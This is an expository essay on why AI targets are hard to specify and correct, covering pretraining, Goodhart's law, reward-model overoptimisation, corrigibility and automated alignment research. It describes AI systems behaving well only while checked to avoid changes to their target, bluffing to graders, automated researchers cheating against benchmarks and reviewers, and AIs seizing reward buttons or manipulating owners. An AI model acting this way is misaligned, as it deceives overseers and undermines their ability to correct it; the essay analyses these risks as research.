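A pointer can be much shorter than what it points to. If a model had a million separate concepts, picking one out would take only about 20 bits, however complicated that concept was. Real concepts don't come in a numbered list, but the example shows how pretraining could greatly reduce the information developers have to supply.

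In his essay on human-like motivations, Carlsmith uses this to criticise the comparison between training and evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to point to, whereas later training can point to concepts a language model already has. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, also thinks that basic training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. Someone discussing Belrose and Pope's essay noted that assistants that learned to follow instructions from English examples can also follow instructions in other languages. The English examples didn't contain the information needed to do this, so the model must have got it from pretraining.

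Grace argued in 2022 that learning from data also avoids a kind of error that worried Yudkowsky, who imagined an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. She compared this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. A system that has learned what faces look like from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Similarly, someone listing human values might forget boredom, but a system that learned from people would come across it constantly.

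This is a strong reply to the fear that designers will forget something obvious. It works less well for situations missing from the data. Every photograph of a face shows a nose, but none of the care home's records show sedation. Pretraining helps even there, because people have written a great deal about sedating patients for the convenience of staff, and a modern language model would have learned from this writing that most of them disapprove.

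A short pointer can still point to the wrong thing. "What is good for the residents" is close to "what the residents' families approve of" and "what looks good in the records", and the three agree on most ordinary days. Designers need cases where the three disagree to tell them apart, as they did with the 32 candidates. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o often did not distinguish helpfulness from flattery.

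The experiments on insecure code also suggest that a small amount of training can redirect what a model has already learned. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o give hostile answers in some conversations, and a much smaller set of sound examples restored a similar model. Both results support the view that pretraining supplies most of the information, but they also show that it supplies enough for either good or bad behaviour, since human writing describes both in detail. Developers still have to supply the small remaining part correctly. Whether a model that can describe what people value will also pursue it is a separate question.

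### Whether a small target is hard to hit

Yudkowsky and Soares revived the argument in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, they argue that if developers keep using methods like today's, future AIs will have preferences very different from ours and, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The book's website explains that an AI may not pursue what it was trained to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. The critics object that the book relies on an analogy with evolution and never sets out a theory that evidence could refute.

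The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in a review of the book that we can't infer much about which goals an AI will get from the share of goals that are good. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun would miss the target, but that doesn't mean they will probably miss if they are aiming at it. One defender of the book replied that if the target is somewhere beyond the Moon and MacAskill has a musket, we can safely predict that he will miss. The defender argued that a small target requires precise methods, which AI companies don't have. On this view, neither human ratings nor a written constitution would reliably produce an AI that wanted to work out what people really value and act on it.

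The musket analogy fairly answers the claim that size is irrelevant, but using it takes for granted how well developers can aim, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith thinks the behaviour of current models should count as evidence on that point. He complains that people worried about alignment often treat strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He also finds it plausible that current models would turn out to have quite alien motivations if people understood them better.

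Someone can accept that the target is tiny and still think developers have a reasonable chance of hitting it. In the 2026 discussion of counting arguments, one participant guessed that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would have an astronomically small chance of being friendly, but that starting from a model trained on human writing would raise this to about 20 per cent, and further training to about 50 per cent. The participant admitted that these were the first numbers that came to mind, but they illustrate how little the rarity of friendly networks among all possible ones may matter once training is considered.

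The defender with the musket also argued that intelligence is simpler to describe than goodness. At its simplest, intelligence is a search through possible actions for those that best achieve some result, whereas human values are many overlapping and conflicting drives. The comparison is weak if it is about practical ability, because language models needed billions of adjustable numbers before they seemed at all intelligent, and a system that plans well in the real world needs an enormous amount of detailed knowledge. Description length therefore supports the claim that the right target is harder to specify than some target, but it doesn't show that the right target takes more information than ability does.

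Bensinger also replied to MacAskill's review, though they argued mostly about policy and how confident anyone should be. MacAskill put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent. He accepted that present safety work might not be enough, but did not see how this could justify near-certainty that AI would take over. He therefore agrees with the book's supporters that developers could miss the right target, but does not think they are almost bound to.

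The size of the target also depends on what developers are trying to build. Carlsmith thinks that an AI's values might have to be exactly right if it were to shape the whole future without accepting correction. He would prefer developers to aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and refuses opportunities to seize control, which he thinks allows much more room for error. Image-recognition software can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes that no person would make. A care-home AI could similarly ignore a few of the twenty faults if it always let the staff overrule its plans.

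Developers would still have to convey this easier target. If they gave an AI an ambitious goal and a list of forbidden actions, it might find a harmful action that was not on the list, a problem called the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, particularly for AIs with many ways of getting power. A general willingness to accept correction would cover more cases than any list. But an AI that accepts correction only while it is too weak to resist would behave just like a generally willing one in every training case where it was weak.

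## Why feedback corrects ability more readily than the target

Developers build abilities by trial and error, and in principle they could correct a target the same way, adding missing information as they find each fault. Bensinger's claim therefore depends partly on whether feedback works as well on targets as it does on abilities. His 2013 post gives three reasons for expecting ability to arrive before Friendliness, one of which is that feedback works much better on ability.

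### Three reasons to expect ability first

One reason is what Bensinger called research inertia. He thought researchers might never suddenly realise that they had to move all their effort from general AI to Friendliness. This is a forecast about researchers, who could prove it wrong by changing what they work on.

Bensinger also argued against Kruel that intelligence helps with nearly every goal and Friendliness with hardly any. He added that short-sighted people would be more eager to build a capable AI than to work out how to make it Friendly. This is less true of companies that sell AI to the public, since a product that lies to its customers will lose some of them. But those companies only need an assistant that treats customers well now, which is much easier than giving it a target that stays good however capable the system becomes.

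The remaining reason is that people can approach intelligence in small steps. An AI slightly better than a human at improving AI could keep improving itself, even if its first design was clumsy. Bensinger thought Friendliness was all or nothing, though others dispute this. He wrote that a half-good being that edited its own moral drives would be at least as likely to end up 40 per cent good as 60 per cent good. He argued that it is easy to reward a machine for getting smarter but hard to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

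Suppose developers try 100 revisions to an AI, each with an even chance of raising or lowering its ability by one point. They test every revision and discard the ones that lower ability, which leaves about 50 and raises ability by about 50 points. Suppose each revision also has an even chance of making the target one point better or worse, independently of its effect on ability, and nobody can measure this. About half of the revisions they keep will make the target worse. On average the target will be no better than before, and it will typically have drifted about 7 points in one direction or the other.

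If the developers could also measure the target, they could keep only the revisions that improved both the target and the ability. They would keep about 25 and gain about 25 points on each measure. Progress would be slower, but the target would improve as steadily as the ability. The argument from small steps therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a better target from a worse one.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

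In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons he expected advanced AI to be lethal. One was that experience provides evidence against wrong beliefs but not against wrong goals.

Suppose a company trains an AI to plan parcel deliveries. If the AI believes that a closed bridge is open, its vans will arrive late, and training can correct the belief. But suppose the company wants parcels to reach their recipients, and the AI has instead learned to maximise the number that drivers mark as delivered. It correctly predicts that drivers in a hurry will leave parcels in the rain and mark them as delivered, so there is no prediction error for training to correct.

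Yudkowsky also argued that questions about what the world is like have roughly one right answer, which very different learners will all approach. But an AI could hold any of an unlimited number of goals and see nothing wrong with its goal even after reflection. He wrote that reality doesn't "hit back" against a system that does what its training rewards in the test cases but is misaligned in a wider range of cases. He concluded that once an AI's abilities begin to carry over to very different situations, they will carry over further than its good behaviour.

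A related explanation, from a LessWrong commenter, is that general ability improves a system's training score on nearly everything, but being aligned doesn't. For example, a delivery AI that cares about recipients will get the same score as one that merely acts as if it does.

A sceptical reader of Yudkowsky's list correctly pointed out that its argument explains why an AI with a hidden fault in its target would pass the tests, but not why developers would be likely to build such an AI. Weak feedback lets errors in the target survive, but how many arise depends on what training tends to produce, which the counting arguments also failed to settle.

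### How an error gets past the tests

Suppose a fault in the target shows up in one of every 100 cases that developers might test, and they test 100 cases chosen independently. Each case has a 99 per cent chance of not showing the fault, so the chance that none of them shows it is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The developers would miss the fault more than a third of the time. With 500 tests they would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, so more testing is a good remedy for this kind of fault. More testing does not help with a fault that appears only in situations the tests leave out, because every test is certain to miss it.

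The people checking the results also have to recognise the fault when it appears. If they do so only half the time, each test has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing it.

| Fault in the target | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Chance that 500 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows in 1 case in 100, and checkers always notice | 37% | 0.7% |
| Shows in 1 case in 100, and checkers notice half the time | 61% | 8% |
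| Shows in 1 case in 100, but checkers never notice | 100% | 100% |
| Shows only in situations outside the tests | 100% | 100% |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because real tests are rarely independent. If the same few people write 100 tests with the same worries in mind, those tests may give no more evidence than a much smaller number of independent ones.

If the delivery AI miscalculates one route in 100, this ability error also has a 37 per cent chance of going undetected in 100 tests. But once the company starts using the AI, a bad route makes a van late whether or not anyone is looking for faults, so every working day is another chance to notice the error. A parcel wrongly marked as delivered reveals a wrong target only if somebody finds out and realises that the driver's carelessness suited the AI's plan.

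### When the grader is mistaken

Checkers may also reward a fault rather than just overlook it. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about another item on Yudkowsky's list, discusses what happens when people's ratings are wrong in a consistent way. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many ratings, but consistent ones don't. One participant gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queueing takes up 95 per cent of the time but only about 30 per cent of what the visitor remembers. Ratings from a thousand visitors would have much the same distortion as ratings from one. An AI trained to raise those ratings would have too little reason to shorten the queues.

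A worse problem arises when a system keeps producing new answers for graders to judge. Suppose a model bluffs in 10 of every 100 answers, claiming to have checked something it hasn't, and the graders catch 6 of the 10. They penalise those 6 and reward the other 4 along with the honest answers. Training will make the obvious bluffs rarer without discouraging the convincing ones. The graders could see bluffing fall from 6 per cent of answers to almost nothing while 4 per cent were still bluffs. If the graders also prefer a convincing bluff to an honest "I don't know", the 4 per cent will grow, and more feedback will make the model worse.

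Developers could collect all the ratings in advance, so that the system can't learn what fools the raters. But if they train a scoring model on the ratings and use it to train the system, the system can learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes instead. The participant who raised this problem wasn't sure that it had to be lethal. Graders also reward a lot of behaviour that really is good, so the system would learn some mixture of doing good and looking good.

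Graders also misjudge ability, but later events often reveal their mistakes. An engineer who approves a faulty bridge design may find out when the bridge cracks. If people approve a faulty target, usually only people can correct the mistake, by thinking again or learning more about what the system did.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, applies this concern to plans in which AI agents do alignment research and each generation helps to align the next. It concentrates on research that looks compelling but contains critical errors that nobody detects, rather than on sabotage by the agents or a recognised failure to find a solution. Undetected errors would lead developers to believe they had aligned the next agent when they had not. The paper considers this a serious risk because important parts of alignment research are vaguely defined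 and hard to supervise.

### Which errors a system would correct itself

A capable system might find and repair some of its own errors, but its target would determine which ones it had reason to repair. Suppose the delivery AI's target is the number of parcels marked as delivered, and it expects 1,000 a day. Fixing a fault in its route planning would raise that number to 1,200. If the company changed the target to count only parcels that had reached the recipient's hands, drivers would spend longer at each door and the number marked as delivered would fall to 900. An AI that understood this would have a reason to fix its route planning and to avoid the change of target, perhaps by behaving well whenever the company was checking.

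This argument applies only to systems that can plan for their own future. The models that became misaligned after training on insecure code showed no sign of resisting correction.

The same tendency would protect a good target. One critic of Yudkowsky's list imagined an AI that comes to value bananas partway through its training. It would have a reason to steer its later training to preserve that value, and its growing ability would help it do so. The critic admits that this is not an airtight argument for safety, and thinks the main difficulty is that training may instil the wrong values. If the critic is right, developers need to correct the target before the system becomes able to protect it. The argument also casts doubt on Bensinger's half-good being, which would presumably try to keep its existing values and remain half good.

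Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, is more hopeful about self-correction. He calls an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it and helps them do so. In a 2017 essay he argued that a sufficiently corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible over time. It would want its overseers to stay in control, so it would tell them about its faults, including any that made it less corrigible. Christiano compared acceptable designs to a broad basin, where a ball released anywhere on the slopes rolls towards the bottom. On this view, developers wouldn't need to specify the right target exactly, because an AI that started out roughly right would help them improve it.

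If each round of correction removed half the remaining faults, 16 faults would fall to one after four rounds. But a fault that stopped the AI from noticing or reporting a certain kind of problem could survive every round, along with the problems it hid.

Yudkowsky objects that corrigibility conflicts with almost any other goal, because an AI can usually do more for its goal by staying in control. He compares training for corrigibility to training a system on a lot of ordinary arithmetic while also requiring it to answer 555 to 222 plus 222. The system might learn that answer in training, but he expects the exception to fail on unfamiliar problems.

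This comparison fits an AI that mainly wants something else and has learned to accept correction as an exception. Christiano has in mind an AI whose target is in large part to help people stay in control, which would have no conflicting rule to revert to. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training would produce the first kind of AI or the second. Feedback can't easily settle this while the AI is too weak to refuse correction.

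### Feedback from users and markets

People notice and punish a lot of unwanted behaviour without any theory of alignment, as ChatGPT's users did when it flattered them. A company that sells AI has a strong incentive to fix any error in the target that annoys its customers.

Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay on brain-like AI, thinks this kind of feedback can go a long way. He points out that most people know nothing about making umbrellas but can tell whether one keeps them dry. He imagines an owner who gives an AI an account with $100,000 in it and promises to press a reward button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner waits a year before pressing the button, to check for law-breaking or other "funny business". Byrnes expects this to work until the AI is capable enough to seize the button or manipulate its owner. But he doesn't think it would give the AI the right target,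 and he compares the owner to someone who supplies an addict with a drug only in return for obedience.

Market pressure also fails to correct faults that customers like, such as milder flattery, and faults they never discover. Customers have even less reason to punish an AI that serves them well at somebody else's expense.

Byrnes was replying to a commenter who doubted that feedback corrects ability more readily than the target, because developers train ability on imperfect proxies too. If they reward papers and code for looking good, the commenter argued, they will get papers and code that look good but don't work. Making an AI extremely capable would then require solving much of the same problem as giving it the right target. Byrnes thought developers could avoid this by withholding the reward until they had seen that the work held up. The commenter replied that waiting for human judgement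 would lose most of the value of automation.

Tom Reed makes a similar point about AI systems that build their successors. He doubts that automating AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, because the systems would run short of good feedback. He thinks isolating a data centre full of brilliant AIs would probably lead to a "Goodhart Singularity", named after Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Models that were otherwise improving fast designed useless AI evaluations for METR, which fits this view.

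The commenter and Reed are right that some abilities are as hard to check as values. For example, it may take years to find out whether someone is good at choosing research directions. But many of the abilities that would make an AI powerful, such as writing software that runs or making money, are fairly easy to check. Ordinary feedback could therefore make an AI formidable while doing less to correct its target and some of its subtler abilities.

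### Whether alignment generalises further than ability

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion. He had come across a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models, that models that score answers usually generalise better than models that produce them.

Millidge expects this because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a mathematical proof takes much less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, and whether they have got it, long before they are good at getting it. When adults go wrong, it is often because they don't know what they want or can't achieve it, and seldom because they mistake a bad situation for a good one.

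His evidence from AI is that the part of a system that scores answers can be very small, sometimes a single layer on top of the much larger model that supplies the knowledge. Language models also seem to judge whether an action is ethical about as well as people do. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome would be good can play safe by assuming it would be bad. A system that is unsure how to achieve something has no such simple rule, since it would get little done if it avoided every uncertain action.

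These are good reasons to expect a capable AI to be able to judge what people would approve of. But Yudkowsky's conclusion was about what an AI would pursue, so Millidge would also need to show that developers can make this judgement control the AI's actions. He admits he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly by planning and partly from habit. He also accepts that a system trained directly against a scoring model may find cases that the model gets badly wrong. Playing safe wouldn't help if the scoring model gave a bad outcome a high score with no sign of uncertainty.

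Byrnes accepts that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful could apply it in many kinds of situations. He is less sure that the motivation would survive if the AI kept developing new ideas and new ways of understanding the world on its own, as humanity has done over thousands of years. In 2025 he argued that no publicly available AI yet did this to any significant degree, so the good behaviour of those systems couldn't show whether the motivation would survive.

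OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers some early evidence on a narrower question. OpenAI trained a model on either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, a stage between a model's general training on text and its later training as an assistant. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour in tests that resembled those documents, but made little difference in more realistic tests of conversation and of work as an agent. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to instil good behaviour this way. But the misaligned documents had just as little effect on the realistic tests, so the experiment doesn't show that good behaviour spreads less readily than bad.

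### Automated researchers and known failures

If the main obstacle to correcting a target is measuring it, developers should be able to reduce target errors steadily once they have a good measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested something close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to build automated researchers that trained small open models to behave better.

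The human researchers chose ten widely studied failures that a model in public use might plausibly show, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, seeking power and revealing private information. They picked failures with public benchmarks so that they could measure success without relying on anyone's open-ended judgement.

For each failure, the automated researchers tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The measure of success on each benchmark was

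share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 40 to 70 out of 100, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gaps closed using a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gaps would have an ordinary average of about 57 per cent but a geometric mean of only 40 per cent. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

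Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results. Their scores rose on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure.

The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, for each failure, to a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in nearly every comparison. But when the automated researchers worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A method can raise its score on one test by exploiting that test's quirks, which is harder with several tests at once.

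For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, according to Anthropic, the automated methods closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while proposals from six people closed an average of 20 per cent.

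The comparison unfairly favoured the automated researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, while the automated researchers learned from each attempt. The best automated method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. The comparison mostly shows how much repeated feedback helps. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea gave them no advantage over letting them choose their own direction.

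In a smaller test, a weaker model helped correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This supports Christiano's hope that AI systems can help people correct AI systems, though it doesn't show that the stronger model would have reported its own faults.

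A monitor found that the automated researchers had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, a researcher resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a better score. In others, researchers copied the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues warn that the automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that later ones might.

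The study doesn't cover target errors that nobody has noticed. An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later one limits the claim to failures that researchers have already characterised well. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and without one the automated researchers have nothing to improve. Others may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

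One suggested remedy is to train a model to predict the next generation of AI's failures from those of earlier generations. Such a model could learn only from failures that someone eventually noticed.

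## How much a small error in the target costs

Developers can correct only the errors they notice, so some errors will probably remain in an AI's target. Even small errors can do a lot of harm, because the harm depends on what the error is about and how hard the AI optimises, as well as on the error's size.

### Four goods and a budget of 100

Suppose an AI must divide a budget of 100 among four goods that people value equally: food, water, shelter and medicine. In one version of the example, the value of the result is the product of the four amounts, each raised to the power 0.25:

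value = food^0.25 × water^0.25 × shelter^0.25 × medicine^0.25

In a formula of this kind, the powers act as weights, and the best plan gives each good a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight. Here each good gets 25, and the value is also 25.

Now suppose the AI's target sets the weight of food 10 per cent too high, at 0.275, and the weight of water 10 per cent too low, at 0.225. The AI spends 27.5 on food, 22.5 on water and 25 on each of the others. By the correct weights, this is worth

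(27.5 × 22.5 × 25 × 25)^0.25 = 25 × (1.1 × 0.9)^0.25 = 25 × 0.99^0.25 ≈ 24.94

which is 99.75 per cent of the best possible value. The loss is tiny because, close to the best plan, another unit of money does nearly the same good wherever the AI spends it. Doubling both errors to 20 per cent would roughly quadruple the loss, but only to about 1 per cent.

If the target leaves out medicine, the AI spends a third of the budget on each of the other three goods and nothing on medicine. The product of the four amounts is then zero, however much the AI provides of the other three.

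The same omission loses far less value if value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts. The best plan again gives each good 25 and is worth 4 × √25 = 20. Without medicine, the value is 3 × √33.3 ≈ 17.32, or 86.6 per cent of the best, because extra food, water and shelter partly make up for having no medicine, which they cannot do in the product. The 10 per cent errors in the weights reduce value about as little in the sum as in the product. How much value an omission loses therefore depends heavily on whether human values are more like the product or the sum, which people dispute.

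### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

An AI with a faulty target may do good before it does harm. Suppose someone spends 70 on medicine and 10 on each of the other goods. An AI whose target leaves out medicine then takes over and gradually moves the medicine money to the other goods. The table shows the true value at each stage as a share of the best possible.

| Spent on each of the other goods | Spent on medicine | Value if the amounts multiply | Value if the square roots add up |
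|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 65% | 89% |
| 25 | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 10 | 91% | 98% |
| 33 | 1 | 55% | 91% |
| 33.3 | 0 | 0% | 87% |

The AI's own score rises from each row to the next. True value also rises at first, because medicine had been getting too much money, but then falls. Anyone who checked the AI's work only early on would have seen nothing but improvement.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A proxy may follow true value closely in ordinary cases, but optimisation selects the cases where the proxy is highest, and in many of these it overstates the true value.

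Chance alone produces part of the gap. If a score is the true value plus a random error, an option with a very high score probably has both a high value and a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

expected value = average value + (score − average score) × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

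Suppose an option's score is its true value plus a random error, and both average zero and vary equally. An option that scores 2 is then worth 1 on average, and an option that scores 10 is worth 5. The gap between score and true value grows from 1 to 5, but true value rises too, so optimising a score with this kind of error gives less than the score suggests without doing harm.

Optimisation becomes harmful when it reaches unfamiliar cases where the proxy no longer tracks true value. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind imagines raters who like a few emojis in an answer. A model that optimises for their ratings puts emojis in everything. The raters never said they would like that, but the proxy had learned only that emojis were good.

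A wider search is more likely to find options that score well on a slightly wrong target but are bad in other ways. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a LessWrong post, imagines people choosing between possible futures by inspecting them. Some futures would look superb to the inspectors but be terrible in other ways. Suppose one future in a million is like this and always gets the top score. A search through 1,000 futures has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one, while a search through a million has a 63 per cent chance. The post also points out that a search through very few futures probably won't find a good one.

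More optimisation would not cause this trouble if the proxy were nearly right everywhere. Suppose a score never differs from the true value by more than 1 point for any option the AI could choose. At worst, the score overrates the option the AI picks by 1 point and underrates the best option by 1 point, so the AI's choice is at most 2 points worse than the best, however hard it optimises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from the much weaker finding that errors were small on the examples someone tested, which is normally all developers have.

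### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting something from an objective must eventually do harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, each with a minimum value, and their utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so after a point, increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

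The designers give a robot an objective that depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as possible, or keeps raising it forever if there is no limit. Nobody changes the objective along the way.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little more of an omitted attribute and use the resources to get slightly more of something in its objective.

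Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster. In the square-root example, spending nothing on medicine reduces the value by 13.4 per cent. For their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They prove that for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation will leave people at or below that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers leave out and whatever method the robot uses to optimise. They also prove the converse, that if the assumption fails, the result does not hold for some incomplete objectives.

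Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the assumption. As the robot produces more of the attributes in its objective, each extra unit does people less good, but to produce it the robot keeps taking away something they need. With a few technical conditions, the harm from each extra unit must eventually exceed the benefit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only revenue and engagement into the objective because these are easier to measure. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. As the system optimises, utility rises, levels off and then falls.

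If none of the four attributes can go below zero, the best arrangement sets each at 5, for a total of 20. Fully optimising the objective sets revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. People lose 29 per cent of the possible value, which is serious but not catastrophic. The theorem's more alarming conclusion, that utility can fall without limit, requires an attribute that can get very bad. Community well-being might be one, though laws and people's resistance would presumably stop a recommendation system from reducing it very far.

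### Updating the objective along the way

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the robot to leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged. Any gain on the objective would then be a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has told it about.

The other remedy is for people to update the objective at regular intervals. At each update, they name the attributes where a little more of the limited resources would currently do the most good. If the robot doesn't waste resources, raising these attributes will make people better off for a while, even if the others fall. People then have to choose new attributes before the robot has gone too far. If the robot might waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, so people can't guarantee a better result than switching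 it off at once and gaining nothing.

Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each update, people name the attribute they care about most and the one they care about least, and the robot keeps the rest constant. Suppose the budget in the four-goods example starts at 10 for food, 20 for water, 30 for shelter and 40 for medicine. If value is the fourth root of the product, this split achieves 88.5 per cent of the best possible value. The scarcest good matters most and the most plentiful matters least, so people first name food and medicine. The robot evens them out at 25 each, which raises the value to 99 per cent. People then name water and shelter, and the robot evens those out too, so all four goods end up at 25 even though each objective mentioned only two.

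Updating the target repeatedly is closer to how companies work than the fixed objective in the main theorem. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days and then changed its tests. But the guarantee holds only if people can see the state of every attribute they care about, the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and it doesn't obstruct them. OpenAI could easily restore its old model, but an AI with reason to protect its target might prevent the next update.

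### Errors other than omissions

The theorem covers only objectives that ignore an attribute completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reviewer named Neth praised the model but pointed out that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Wrong weights are a mild error of this kind and did little harm in the four-goods example, but Cross and colleagues look for more harmful errors of the same kind.

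They imagine an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings that make one train turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The AI's values match people's for three of the four settings, but it values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash.

More generally, if people consider no state of the world perfect, a catastrophic target can pass any test that allows even one state to be valued wrongly. People are somewhat safer if they consider many states perfect. A catastrophic AI must prefer some terrible state to all of those, so it must value every one of them wrongly and would fail a moderately strict test.

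These results show that a catastrophic target could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. In the railway example, an AI that undervalued one of the settings with a single turn would be just as inaccurate on the test but would still let both trains go straight on. The original error does harm only because it makes the AI overrate a terrible outcome, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the danger.

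An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that should pass through one state on the way to its goal. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal but then waits about 1,000 steps for another chance, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. The designers mistakenly also give it 5 points for each step it spends in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. The agent then scores highest by staying in that state forever and never reaching the goal.

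Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent made a similar mistake, though its reward was correct. The mistake is easy to make because people often praise useful steps towards a goal. For example, a manager who gives a small bonus for every meeting about a project may get more meetings than the project needs.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured Goodhart's law in language models from the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large scoring model instead and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the true value. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller scoring models on most of the comparisons. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores.

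They optimised by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small scoring model picks its favourite. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new answers and the original model's. It is the same measure of drift that Ziegler and colleagues had used to keep GPT-2 fluent. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold reward R, compared with the original model's, is

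best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α mainly reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation lowers the reward. Both depend on the scoring model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the reward peaks when d is α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value when d is α ÷ β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero when d = 5. In the reinforcement learning formula, the reward peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually.

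The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted results well for up to 60,000. Larger scoring models and more comparisons generally produced higher gold rewards. Penalising drift worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward available at a given amount of drift, though the researchers warned this might depend on their settings.

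"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same drift for both, and the gap between the small scoring model's score and the gold reward was almost the same too. This is some evidence that a more capable model doesn't always exploit a faulty target more. But neither model could do much except write text, and a much more capable system might find ways to get a high score that neither could.

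Researchers later found similar curves for some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate scoring model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true value. A different curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall it describes.

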